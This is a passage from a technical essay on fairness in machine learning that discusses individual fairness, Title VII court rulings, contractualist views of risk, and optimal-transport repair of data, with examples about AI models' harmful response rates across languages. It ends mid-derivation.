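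The third objection is that individual fairness presupposes moral judgments about what is fair. Fleisher compares two universities. At one, a model learns to prefer white applicants by imitating the admissions committee's past decisions. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university's model adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric, so deciding which one is fair requires a prior moral judgment. One could reply that a metric is still useful for collecting such judgments and applying them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. Fleisher's argument here supports Binns's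 view that moral assumptions come before the choice of measure.

The last objection is that some values may have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades are equal and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, so that distance from Alice measures how far someone falls short. Fleisher represents the committee's indecision by equal distances:

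d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1300)

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320)

But Claire's application is better with the higher score, so

d(Alice, Claire with 1320) < d(Alice, Claire with 1300).

No set of numbers satisfies all three conditions, and so no metric can represent the committee's values.

If this is right, it weakens Binns's second premise, because a panel could state all its assumptions and still find no individual measure to compare with statistical parity. Fleisher argues that group measures avoid the problem because they require only knowing who belongs to which group. Fleisher also considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, but a ranking does not show how large the differences are, so it constrains decisions less. Sahlgren and Laitinen examine what several philosophical accounts of incommensurable values imply for fair machine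 learning.

One could also use an approximate metric. Suppose the distances from Alice are 0.31 for Claire with a score of 1300, 0.30 for Claire with 1320, and 0.305 for Bridget. Each of Claire's distances then differs from Bridget's by only 0.005, so the metric comes close to representing the committee's indecision. The approximation works less well if the committee would still be undecided after Claire's score rose by 200 points. Harm scores raise the same difficulty, because they place a leaked address and a dangerous medical answer on one scale.

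### Two court rulings on averages

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned four Black employees of a state agency who were provisional supervisors. To keep those positions, they first had to pass a written test, which they failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with almost 80% of the 259 white candidates. The four sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted candidates from the list of those who had passed, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action program. It promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

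The court rejected the defense by five votes to four. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the law focuses mainly on the individual employee, and that an employer may not discriminate against some members of a group merely because it treats other members well. The state could still try to defend the test by showing that it measured skills relevant to the job.

Justice Powell objected in dissent that the four employees "cannot have it both ways". They had no direct proof of intentional discrimination. They claimed disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice had excluded a disproportionate share of their group. Powell argued that they could not use group figures from one step to prove discrimination and then dismiss the group figures for the whole process. He also warned that employers might respond by adopting simple quotas.

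Powell's objection has some force. A white candidate who failed the same irrelevant test could not have brought this claim on these figures, so the protection for individuals depended on a group statistic. But *Teal* is hard to fit into Binns's account. Both sides accepted the pass rates and the promotion rates, yet they disagreed about whether the later average was a defense to a complaint about the earlier step. A similar question could arise about a model whose input filter wrongly blocks many prompts in Swahili. Its developer might point out that the Swahili prompts that get through receive unusually helpful answers. Those answers could raise the Swahili average to the English one, but they would not help the users whose prompts the filter blocked.

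Four years earlier, in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had considered a policy based on a true average difference between women and men. Women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer, and the department made them contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. The Court held that this violated Title VII. Many of the women would die earlier than the average man, and would have received smaller paychecks without any compensating benefit in retirement. The majority wrote that even a true generalization about a class does not justify disadvantaging a person to whom it does not apply.

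Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, argued that a woman can refute the generalization that women are too weak for a job by showing that she is strong enough, but can't refute a prediction about her lifespan until long after the pension plan has collected her money. Justice Blackmun similarly thought it unrealistic to demand individualized analysis in insurance, because nobody can know in advance when an employee will die.

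The majority did not demand individualized justice either. Charging men and women the same amount also relies on an average, taken over all employees instead of one sex, and the majority acknowledged that the better risks in any insurance pool subsidize the poorer ones. It also allowed an employer to set aside equal contributions and let retirees use the money to buy whatever pension they could on the open market, where, as Burger noted, insurers could go on using separate mortality tables. So *Manhart* prohibits employers from using one kind of average against individuals but does not prohibit averaging in general. This fits Binns's third premise, since even a ruling that emphasizes the individual did not achieve individualized justice.

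### A small risk for everyone or certain harm to a few

Both court cases involve comparisons between groups. We can use models U and V to ask about averages without that complication. U answers each of 1,000 prompts harmfully 1% of the time, while V always answers ten of them harmfully and never the other 990. Suppose that each prompt comes from a different user, who sends it once and suffers any harm that results, and that all the harms are equally bad. U then harms ten users on average, and V harms exactly ten.

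If only total harm matters, U and V are equally bad. This aggregative view gives every user's harm the same weight, so it never favors more total harm for the sake of spreading risk evenly. By contrast, someone who preferred an even spread might choose a version of U with a harm rate of 1.2% over V, and would then be accepting two additional harmed users on average. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) argues that society can regulate ordinary risky conduct only by principles that take into account how many people are affected, so that small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one.

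The main alternative in this debate is contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It permits an action only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them up. Zameska (2025) explains in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists disagree about how to assess a complaint about risk. On the ex ante view, the complaint depends on a person's prospects beforehand, so a 1% chance of harm gives a much weaker complaint than certain harm. On the ex post view, a complaint has the full weight of the harm, however unlikely it was.

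In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with examples about vaccinating a million children against a deadly virus. One vaccine gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. A second is certain to save 999,000 children and certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose identities are already known. About 1,000 children die either way, but no child is certain to die with the first vaccine. A third vaccine would save every child but leave each with a lesser harm. On the ex ante view, we may choose the first vaccine over the third, because a 0.1% risk of death can be a better prospect for each child than a certain lesser harm. We may not choose the second over the third, because the 1,000 children who would be certain to die have a stronger complaint than anyone else.

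U resembles the vaccine with the independent risks, and V resembles the one with the doomed children. The strongest ex ante complaint against U is a 1% chance of harm, whereas each of V's ten unlucky users can complain of certain harm. An ex ante contractualist should therefore prefer U. On the ex post view the two are nearly equivalent, because the chance that U harms nobody is only about 1 in 23,000, and anyone it does harm has a complaint of full weight. But flying is nearly certain to kill someone eventually, and if improbability never weakens a complaint, as on the ex post view, it is hard to see how other passengers' convenience could justify aviation.

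The ex ante and aggregative views give different answers here even though every probability is known and nobody disputes what caused the harm. Stating the assumptions more fully, as Binns recommends, would not remove the disagreement. At least for harm, the choice between protecting each individual and limiting average harm is therefore partly one of principle. This is an inference from the example, as Binns writes about fairness and does not discuss risk.

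The ex ante verdict also depends on what people know. A user of V who doesn't know which prompts are bad might estimate the risk at 1%, just as a user of U would. If complaints depend on such estimates, the two models are equal until somebody identifies the ten prompts. V then becomes much worse, even though the same ten users suffer the same harm either way. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* criticizes ex ante views for giving moral significance to irrelevant information about personal identity. One could avoid this problem by using objective probabilities, which are 100% for the ten prompts whether or not anyone has found them.

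Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they faced. U is presumably better on this view, since the people harmed by V suffer the same harm as those harmed by U and also had no chance of escaping it.

Zameska defends the ex post view against a different demand for equality. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer formulates the principle that we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are distributed across outcomes. Zameska asks us to choose between two acts, each with a one-in-six chance of killing someone. One is to fire a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person in front of us. The other is to destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues that we must destroy the box, because we owe a justification only to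 actual people, and if the box is empty, shooting at the person instead would have spared nobody.

This does not distinguish U from V if all 1,000 users exist, because actual people are put at risk under U and harmed under V. It might distinguish them if nobody knew whether anyone would send one of V's ten prompts. V's possible victims would then be like the person who may or may not be in the box, and Zameska's argument would count against U.

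Someone who prefers U must still decide what its developer owes the users it harms. On the ex ante view, these users have no valid complaint, because their risk of harm was small. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view therefore cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

Similar disagreements arise over how to improve a model. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses the tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing harm on each of 990 prompts and a 50% chance on each of ten others, and its developer has time for only one fix. Halving the risk on the 990 would prevent 4.95 harms on average, while reducing the risk on the ten from 50% to 10% would prevent four. The aggregative view favors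 the first fix, while the ex ante view favors the second. John finds that ex ante contractualism captures common intuitions about many such cases but may not fit all of them.

So far each user has sent one prompt once. If all 1,000 users send their own prompts once a day for a year, both models produce 3,650 harmful answers on average. But V gives all of them to the same ten users, while U gives at least one to about 974 users. If the harm can happen to a person only once, as with a fatal overdose, U is far worse even on the aggregative view. The ex ante argument for U also fails, because a 1% risk per prompt has become a 97% risk per person.

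## Total repair of a distribution and what it does to an individual

One way to close a large gap between two groups' outcomes is to change the data before anyone makes a decision, so that the groups no longer differ. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) worked out how to repair data in this way in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*.

After a total repair, the data have exactly the same distribution in both groups. Any decision rule that uses only the repaired data therefore has the same distribution of outcomes in both groups, which is statistical parity. Deleting the group label does not have this effect because, as Gordaliza Pastor's *Fair Learning* points out, a classifier can often reconstruct the label from features that correlate with it.

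### How well the data reveal the group

Suppose someone sees a person's data and has to guess whether the person belongs to group A or group B. The balanced error rate is the average of the guesser's error rates in the two groups, so a large group counts no more than a small one. Tossing a coin gives 50%. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved that the lowest balanced error rate anyone can achieve is

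½ × (1 − total variation distance between the groups' data).

To prove this, let R be the set of records for which the guesser answers "B", and let P_A(R) and P_B(R) be the shares of groups A and B whose records are in R. The guesser is wrong about a share P_A(R) of group A and a share 1 − P_B(R) of group B, so the balanced error rate is ½ × (1 − [P_B(R) − P_A(R)]). The best guesser chooses R to maximize P_B(R) − P_A(R), and this maximum is the total variation distance by definition.

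A hiring rule is also a guesser if we read "hired" as "B" and "rejected" as "A". The gap between the groups' hiring rates therefore can't exceed the total variation distance, and every rule satisfies parity only if that distance is zero. Feldman and colleagues turned this into a test for bias that doesn't require access to the employer's algorithm. The test uses the 80% rule, a US guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If the lower rate is a, a hiring rule breaks the guideline exactly when its balanced error rate as a guesser is at most ½ − a/8. If an auditor shows that nobody can guess the group that well, then no rule whose lower rate is a breaks the guideline.

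This test becomes very demanding when the outcome is rare. With a selection rate of 40%, the auditor must rule out guessers with an error rate of 45% or less. With a rate of 1%, the threshold is 49.875%, almost the 50% error rate of a coin toss. The same applies to harmful responses, since two distributions with a total variation distance of 0.01 can have harm rates of 1% and 2%.

### Moving both groups to the middle

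Any common distribution achieves parity, even one that gives everyone the same score and makes the data useless. Del Barrio and colleagues recommend using the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. They measure distance with W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the square root of the average squared distance moved. The barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average squared W₂ distance to the groups' distributions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, π_A and π_B.

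For a single score, the barycenter has an explicit formula. Let F_A(x) be the share of group A with a score of at most x, and let F_A⁻¹(t), the quantile function, give the score at rank t, so that F_A⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median. The barycenter's quantile function is the weighted average

F⁻¹(t) = π_A F_A⁻¹(t) + π_B F_B⁻¹(t).

To repair the score x of someone in group A, we find the person's rank in that group, F_A(x), and take the score at the same rank in the barycenter, F⁻¹(F_A(x)). We repair scores in group B the same way.

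Suppose group A has three people with scores of 20, 40 and 60, and group B has three with 40, 60 and 80. The groups are equally large, so the repaired score at each rank is midway between the two groups' scores at that rank.

| Rank within the group | Score in A | Score in B | Repaired score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Highest | 60 | 80 | 70 |

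Before the repair, the total variation distance between the two groups is 1/3, because only the values 20 and 80 reveal a person's group. The best guesser has a balanced error rate of 1/3. After the repair, the distance is zero, and no guesser can do better than a coin toss, which has a balanced error rate of 1/2.

Feldman and colleagues use the median of the groups' scores at each rank instead of the weighted average. The median minimizes the sum of the ordinary earthmover distances to the groups. With two groups, any score between the two groups' scores minimizes the sum equally well, and their example uses the midpoint.

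### What happens to individuals

The repair keeps everyone's rank within their group. Feldman and colleagues prove this for their version and regard it as the reason an employer can still use the data, since stronger applicants stay ahead of weaker ones from the same group. But people with equal raw scores no longer get equal treatment if they belong to different groups. In the example, a score of 60 becomes 70 in A and 50 in B, and a score of 40 becomes 50 in A and 30 in B.

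The differences can be larger than this. In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, women's SAT scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625. A woman with 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's mean, so she gets 437.5. She and the man started with the same score, but their repaired scores are 187.5 points apart.

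Repair also changes the differences between people in the same group. Two men who were 10 points apart are now 15 apart, while two women who were 10 apart are now 7.5 apart. A decision rule that treats similar repaired scores similarly may therefore break the Lipschitz condition for the original scores, both between groups and among the men.

Whether this is unfair depends on why the groups differ, as Binns's argument implies. The person in B with 60 has a legitimate complaint if the raw scores measure ability equally well in both groups, but not if discrimination lowered every score in A by 20 points. The repair formula is the same in both cases. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. That rule ranks students within schools, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

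Who gains and who loses also depends on the decision that follows. If the pass mark in the example is 60, one person in A and two in B pass before the repair. Afterwards only the two people with 70 pass, so the repair equalizes the pass rates by failing someone in B who used to pass, and nobody is better off. If the pass mark is 50, the same people pass before the repair, but afterwards two in each group pass, because the person in A with 40 now has 50.

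### The cost in accuracy

Repair removes information, so decisions may become less accurate. Del Barrio and colleagues compare the lowest error rate achievable from the original data and the group label with the lowest achievable from the repaired data. They assume that, within each group, a person's chance of the outcome being predicted, such as repaying a loan, changes by at most K per unit of distance. If a repair moves the groups' distributions μ_A and μ_B to a common distribution ν, their theorem states that the error rate rises by at most

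2√2 · K · √(π_A W₂(μ_A, ν)² + π_B W₂(μ_B, ν)²).

Choosing the barycenter for ν makes this bound as small as possible, which is their justification for using it.

The bound then simplifies. Write W for the distance W₂(μ_A, μ_B) between the groups. The barycenter lies at distance π_B W from A and π_A W from B, so the sum under the square root is π_A π_B² W² + π_B π_A² W² = π_A π_B W². The result is

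2√2 · K · √(π_A π_B) · W.

The 2018 preprint, which preceded a conference paper by Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), instead ends its derivation with √2 · K · π_A π_B · W². This line omits the square root and a factor of 2. It can't be right, because its value changes with the units of the scores. In the example with three people per group, W is 20. If K is 0.01 per point, the corrected bound is 28 percentage points, but the preprint's last line gives 141. If we divide all the scores by 100, so that W is 0.2 and K is 1, the corrected bound is still 28 points, but the preprint's line gives 1.4. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) restates the result with the square root, although its last line also has √2 where the line before has 2√2.

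A more serious problem is that the theorem needs an assumption the preprint doesn't state. Suppose two equally large groups have identical scores, but everyone in A repays and nobody in B does. No data have to move, so the bound is zero. Yet a lender who sees only the scores is wrong half the time, while one who also knows the group is never wrong. The proof fails here because its classifier still uses the group label alongside the repaired data, so it need not satisfy parity. The bound does hold if the chance of repaying depends on the score in the same way in both groups.

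When a model predicts a number, a theorem in the 2020 review gives the exact increase in error from requiring parity. If the original scores are the best possible predictions and have continuous distributions, the mean squared error rises by π_A π_B W². This expression has no square root because the error itself is squared. In the three-person example the increase is 100, consistent with everyone's score moving by 10. *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* (2020) derives the best predictor that satisfies parity and finds that the distribution of its predictions is the barycenter. A developer can therefore repair a model's predictions without changing its inputs.

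### Splitting one person between several scores

The formula pairs each person in one group with someone at the same rank in the other, which fails when the groups differ in size. Suppose A has two people, with scores of 20 and 60, and B has three, with scores of 40, 60 and 80. If half of A passes some test after the repair, half of B must pass too, but half of three people is one and a half, so somebody's result has to depend on chance.

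Optimal transport handles this by splitting each person's share of their group's probability, which is one-half in A and one-third in B. It matches two-thirds of the lower-scoring A person's share with the person in B who scored 40, and one-third with the person who scored 60. It matches one-third of the higher-scoring A person's share with the person who scored 60, and two-thirds with the person who scored 80. With weights of 2/5 for A and 3/5 for B, the four pairs have repaired scores of 32, 44, 60 and 72. The middle person in B belongs to two of these pairs, so they get either 44 or 60, each with probability one-half. If the pass mark is 50, exactly half of each group passes on average.

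A simpler method gives each person the average of their repaired scores. This produces 36 and 68 in A, and 32, 52 and 72 in B. Averaging removes the parity that splitting achieved, because the two groups have no score in common and anyone who sees a repaired score can identify the person's group with certainty.

Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two methods on census records of 29,825 people, using five numerical features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained two classifiers on the original data, repaired a test sample and applied the classifiers to it. Before the repair, the share of women predicted to have a high income was about half the share of men. The third row of the table shows the method of Feldman and colleagues, who repair each feature separately.

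| Repair | Ratio of women's rate to men's, logistic regression | Error | Ratio, random forest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Averaging | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| Splitting | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Splitting achieved exact parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, though the random forest still made noticeably more errors than before. Repairing the features one at a time is not enough because two groups can match on every feature but differ in how the features are related. For example, older people might work longer hours in one group and shorter hours in the other, even though age and hours each have the same distribution in both. A classifier that uses both features could still tell the groups apart.

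Neither classifier needed retraining, because total repair gives parity for any rule applied to the repaired data. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, also change an existing model's inputs but not the model itself.

A transport plan computed from a sample covers only the people in it, so a lender would have to recompute the whole plan whenever a new applicant arrived. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the plan smoothly to new people. The extension preserves cyclical monotonicity, a property that generalizes rank preservation to several features, where people have no single natural ranking. The extension assumes that new applicants come from the same distribution as the old ones.

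### Repair without group labels

All these methods require each person's group, since they move a score of 60 up in A and down in B. Often nobody has this information. US rules, for instance, generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or religion. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, design a single map that they apply to everyone, whatever their group. To compute it, they need each group's distribution in the wider population, perhaps from a census, and they assume that the data at hand are an unbiased sample of that population.

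A group-blind map treats equal raw scores equally, so it avoids the complaint of the person in B with 60. But it can erase large differences in score, as the example with three people per group shows. Scores of 40 and 60 are equally common in A and B, so whatever the map does with them affects both groups equally and can't narrow the gap. The remaining scores are the 20 in A and the 80 in B, the lowest and highest of all, and parity requires the map to give both the same repaired score, or the same probabilities of each score if it is random. Total repair therefore gives up either equal treatment of equal scores, if it uses group labels, or people's ranks, if it doesn't. A better algorithm would not help, because this follows from the definition of parity.

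Zhou and Mareček also choose a different target. They imagine a school whose exam has changed, lowering the scores of disadvantaged applicants in particular. The school still uses the pass mark it set for the old exam. They move the new scores to the old distribution instead of a barycenter, so that the pass mark keeps its meaning.

### Using transport to find affected individuals

Optimal transport can also show whom a classifier treats differently, without changing any data. *FlipTest*, by Emily Black, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson (2019), uses it to match each member of one group with a similar member of the other, then runs the classifier on both. The people whose outcome differs from that of their match form the "flipset". The method then ranks the features most associated with these differences.

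The flipset can reveal problems that don't show up in group rates. Suppose a model hires 30% of women and 30% of men, but 10% of the women were rejected while their male matches were hired, and another 10% were hired while their matches were rejected. The flips cancel out, so parity holds, but one woman in five would have had a different result with her match's data. In general, the difference between the groups' rates equals the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flips.

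A flip doesn't prove discrimination. The match is a statistical counterpart, and may differ from the person in ways that justify the decision. A different measure of distance would also produce different matches. A developer could use the same test on a language model by matching Swahili prompts with English ones and examining the pairs in which only one response is harmful.

### Repairing toward a safe reference

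A midpoint is a reasonable target for fairness, which requires only that the groups end up the same, but it can be a bad target for safety. Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10, and 1% of English responses and 9% of Swahili responses score 10, while the rest score 0. If both languages count equally, the barycenter has 1% of responses at 10, 8% at 5 and the rest at 0. If any score above 4 counts as harmful, the repair raises the English harm rate from 1% to 9% and leaves the Swahili rate at 9%. With a threshold of 6, both rates would be 1% after the repair, so parity holds in either case.

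A safety repair should therefore move the model's outputs to a reference distribution that is already safe enough, much as the school moves its new scores to the old distribution. If the match is exact, every event has the same probability under the repaired model as under the reference, including the event that a response is harmful. So if the reference has a harm rate of 0.1%, the repaired model does too.

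That conclusion requires matching the right distribution. Suppose users ask equally often about two mushrooms, one edible and one poisonous. A safe reference answers "yes, you can eat it" about the first and "no" about the second. A model that gives the opposite answers also says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so its distribution of responses matches the reference's even though every answer is wrong. The match has to be between distributions of prompt-response pairs, or of the harm scores of those pairs.

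Even a correct match does not determine which prompts remain dangerous. Model V from earlier always answers ten of its 1,000 prompts harmfully. Repairing it until its harm scores match a reference with a harm rate of 0.1% means making nine-tenths of those harmful answers harmless. The repair could fix nine prompts completely and leave the tenth always answered harmfully, which gives no protection to a user who sends that prompt. It could also leave each of the ten with a 10% chance of a harmful answer, like the split scores above.

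The exception is a reference that never produces a harmful response. If the average chance of harm is zero, it must be zero for every prompt that has positive probability in the prompt distribution, so an exact match also protects each of those prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside that distribution.

The two fields also differ in how a repair is carried out. A lender can replace a score of 60 with 70 and feed the new number to a classifier. Replacing a harm score of 9 with 2 achieves nothing unless someone also finds or generates a response to the same prompt that deserves a 2.

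### Steering a model's internal representations

Developers can also change a language model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it derives from text and uses to compute its answer. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) describes a method for moving the distribution of such representations, or of ordinary data, to the nearest "ideal" one. A distribution is ideal if the most accurate classifier for it is exactly group-fair, however one weighs false positives against false negatives. The method measures nearness by KL divergence, which compares distributions by the ratios of their probabilities. The paper gives efficient algorithms for standard families such as normal distributions. In one experiment, steering a language model's representations reduced bias in predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

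This is a weaker requirement than total repair because only the best classifiers have to be fair. A poorly trained classifier could still treat the groups differently. The result is also exact only if the representations follow the assumed family of distributions, and real representations do so only approximately.

Making the groups' representations identical would be a safety risk when the groups contain different shares of harmful requests. Suppose 10% of Swahili prompts and 5% of English prompts ask for something dangerous, and the model's representations separate dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly. If steering makes the Swahili distribution identical to the English one, only 5% of Swahili prompts can have representations that look dangerous. A filter that reads these representations would then flag 5% of prompts in each language and miss at least half of the dangerous ones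 in Swahili.

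## Partial repair and the difference between distance moved and harm removed

Total repair makes two groups' data identical, but it can change people's scores a great deal and make decisions less accurate. To limit these effects, developers can repair the data only partly, by an amount λ between 0 (no change) and 1 (total repair). The two methods of partial repair can leave very different amounts of information about group membership at the same λ. Similarly, in safety, a model's outputs can move much of the way towards a safe reference and remain just as harmful as before.

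### Moving everyone part of the way, or some people all the way

Feldman and colleagues proposed geometric repair, which moves every score a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. If x is the original score and T(x) is the repaired one, the new score is (1 − λ)x + λT(x). Random repair, an alternative from del Barrio and colleagues, tosses a biased coin for each person, who gets T(x) with probability λ and otherwise keeps x.

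In the earlier example, group A had scores of 20, 40 and 60, group B had 40, 60 and 80, and total repair gave both groups 30, 50 and 70. Geometric repair with λ = 0.5 gives 25, 45 and 65 in A, and 35, 55 and 75 in B. Before the repair, the best guesser had a balanced error rate of one third. After it, no score occurs in both groups, so anyone who sees an exact score can identify the person's group with certainty. The repair has halved the distance between the groups but made them easier to tell apart. The groups have no scores in common at any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

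Part of this comes from having only three people per group, but the problem doesn't go away when scores are continuous. Del Barrio and colleagues consider one group with scores spread uniformly over the interval [K, K + 1] and another with scores spread uniformly over [−K − 1, −K]. If the groups are equally large, the barycenter is the uniform distribution on [−1/2, 1/2]. Total repair moves the upper group down by K + 1/2 and the lower group up by the same amount. Geometric repair moves each group by λ(K + 1/2), so the intervals, which started 2K + 1 apart from left end to left end, are now (1 − λ)(2K + 1) apart. Two intervals of length 1 overlap only if this shift is less than 1, and the total variation distance between the groups is therefore

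min(1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1)).

With K = 2, this is min(1, 5(1 − λ)), so the groups remain perfectly distinguishable until λ passes 0.8. With K = 50, they remain so until λ passes 100/101, or about 0.99.

Their explanation uses couplings, which are ways of pairing values from two distributions. The total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the paired values differ. Total repair pairs each person in one group with people in the other who have the same repaired value z. If two paired people started at different scores x and y, geometric repair gives them λz + (1 − λ)x and λz + (1 − λ)y, which are closer together but still different unless λ = 1. This pairing therefore gives the same upper bound on the total variation distance at every λ below 1.

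Under random repair, we can give both members of a pair the same coin toss. They then receive the same value z with probability at least λ, so the total variation distance is at most 1 − λ. A slightly stronger result follows from the definition. If ν is the target distribution, the repaired distribution of group A is the mixture λν + (1 − λ)μ_A, and likewise for B. Both groups share the part λν, so the difference in the probability of any event is exactly 1 − λ times what it was before. Random repair therefore multiplies the total variation distance by 1 − λ. By the same reasoning, it multiplies the earthmover distance by 1 − λ, as geometric repair does.

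With K = 2, the results are as follows.

| λ | Earthmover distance, either method | Total variation, geometric | Total variation, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.8, geometric and random repair leave the groups equally far apart in earthmover distance. But the best possible predictor of group membership makes no mistakes after geometric repair, while its balanced error rate after random repair is 40%. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) also identifies control over total variation as the difference between the two methods.

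The loss of accuracy is also easy to calculate for random repair, because a fixed classifier's error rate is 1 − λ times its error on the original data plus λ times its error on the fully repaired data. In the census experiment described earlier, the random forest misclassified 16.8% of people before the repair and 20.5% after a total repair with splitting, so random repair with λ = 0.5 should give an error rate of about 18.7%.

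A third definition of partial repair limits the difference between the groups directly. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) sets a tolerance for the difference between the groups' probabilities at each value the repaired data can take, and uses these tolerances to derive an upper limit on the total variation distance. Small tolerances can add up to a large distance when there are many values. If the groups' probabilities may differ by up to 0.001 at each of 1,000 values, the total variation distance can reach 0.5, since it is half the sum of the differences.

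### Where geometric repair works well

Total variation covers every possible decision rule, including one that accepts people with scores of 35, 55 and 75 and rejects everyone else. Most real rules are simpler and accept everyone above some threshold. For these rules, geometric repair shrinks the gap between the groups' acceptance rates in proportion to how far it moves their scores together, at least on average across thresholds.

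Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, apply geometric repair to a model's output scores, which run from 0 to 1. They measure the gap between two groups' selection rates at each threshold and average it over all thresholds. This average equals the earthmover distance between the groups' scores, because on a line that distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. They prove that geometric repair multiplies the average gap by exactly 1 − λ, and that the average change in people's scores is λ times the average change under total repair. No other model that changes scores by the same average amount or less has a smaller average gap.

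In the three-person example, partial repair halves the average gap in pass rates but doesn't halve the gap at every pass mark. Before repair, the groups' pass rates differ by one third at every pass mark above 20 and up to 80, so the average gap over pass marks from 0 to 100 is 0.2. After geometric repair with λ = 0.5, the average is 0.1. The gap has vanished at half of those pass marks, such as 60, and is still one third at the other half, such as 50, rather than shrinking to one sixth at all of them. An employer who has already fixed the pass mark at 50 therefore gets no benefit from the repair.

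Partial repair is sometimes better than total repair even when accuracy doesn't matter. Total repair equalizes selection rates, but a developer may want to equalize something else, such as the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects). If the outcome is more common in one group than another, making the groups' scores identical can go past the point where the gap in true positive rates is smallest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that the average gap in true positive rates, false positive rates or sums of the two is a convex function of the amount of repair, λ, so a simple search finds the best amount.

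They tested this on census data, predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. For a logistic regression and two racial groups, the best λ was about 0.73. It reduced the average gap in true positive rates from 0.219 to 0.025 and the gap at the worst threshold from 0.430 to 0.068. A method equivalent to total repair reduced the average gap about as much, to 0.028, but the worst gap only to 0.129. Repair did not always reduce the worst gap. For a different model, with men and women as the groups and a measure combining both kinds of error, the average gap fell slightly, from 0.035 to 0.032, while the worst gap rose from 0.077 to 0.079.

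Random repair and geometric repair have the same average effect on selection gaps and scores, so the advantage of geometric repair is in how it treats individuals. It preserves everyone's rank within their group, whereas random repair can reverse the order of two people. With K = 2, two people in the upper group might have scores of 2.9 and 2.1. If the coin flip moves only the first, that person drops to 0.4, far below the other. Random repair can also give different scores to two people in the same group with identical records, which a supporter of individual fairness would find hard to accept.

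Geometric repair also causes fewer large errors. In the three-person example, total repair moves everyone by 10 points. With λ = 0.5, geometric repair moves everyone by 5 points, for a mean squared change of 25. Random repair moves half of the people by 10 points, for a mean squared change of 50. If the original scores were the best possible predictions, these values are also the increases in mean squared error.

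### When a small distance limits harm

For safety, we can replace one of the two groups with a safe reference. How harmful a model can be if its outputs are close to the reference depends on the kind of closeness.

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10 and 5 or more counts as harmful. If every response in the reference scores 4.9 and every response from the model scores 5, the earthmover distance between them is 0.1, but the harm rate is zero for the reference and 100% for the model. We could make the distance as small as we like by choosing a reference score closer to 5, so a small earthmover distance does not by itself limit the harm rate.

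It does if the reference keeps its distance from the harmful region. Suppose every reference output is at least r away from every harmful output. Take the coupling that achieves the earthmover distance W₁, and let X be the reference output and Y the model output in a random pair. Whenever Y is harmful, the distance between X and Y is at least r. The average distance is therefore at least r times the probability that Y is harmful, which gives

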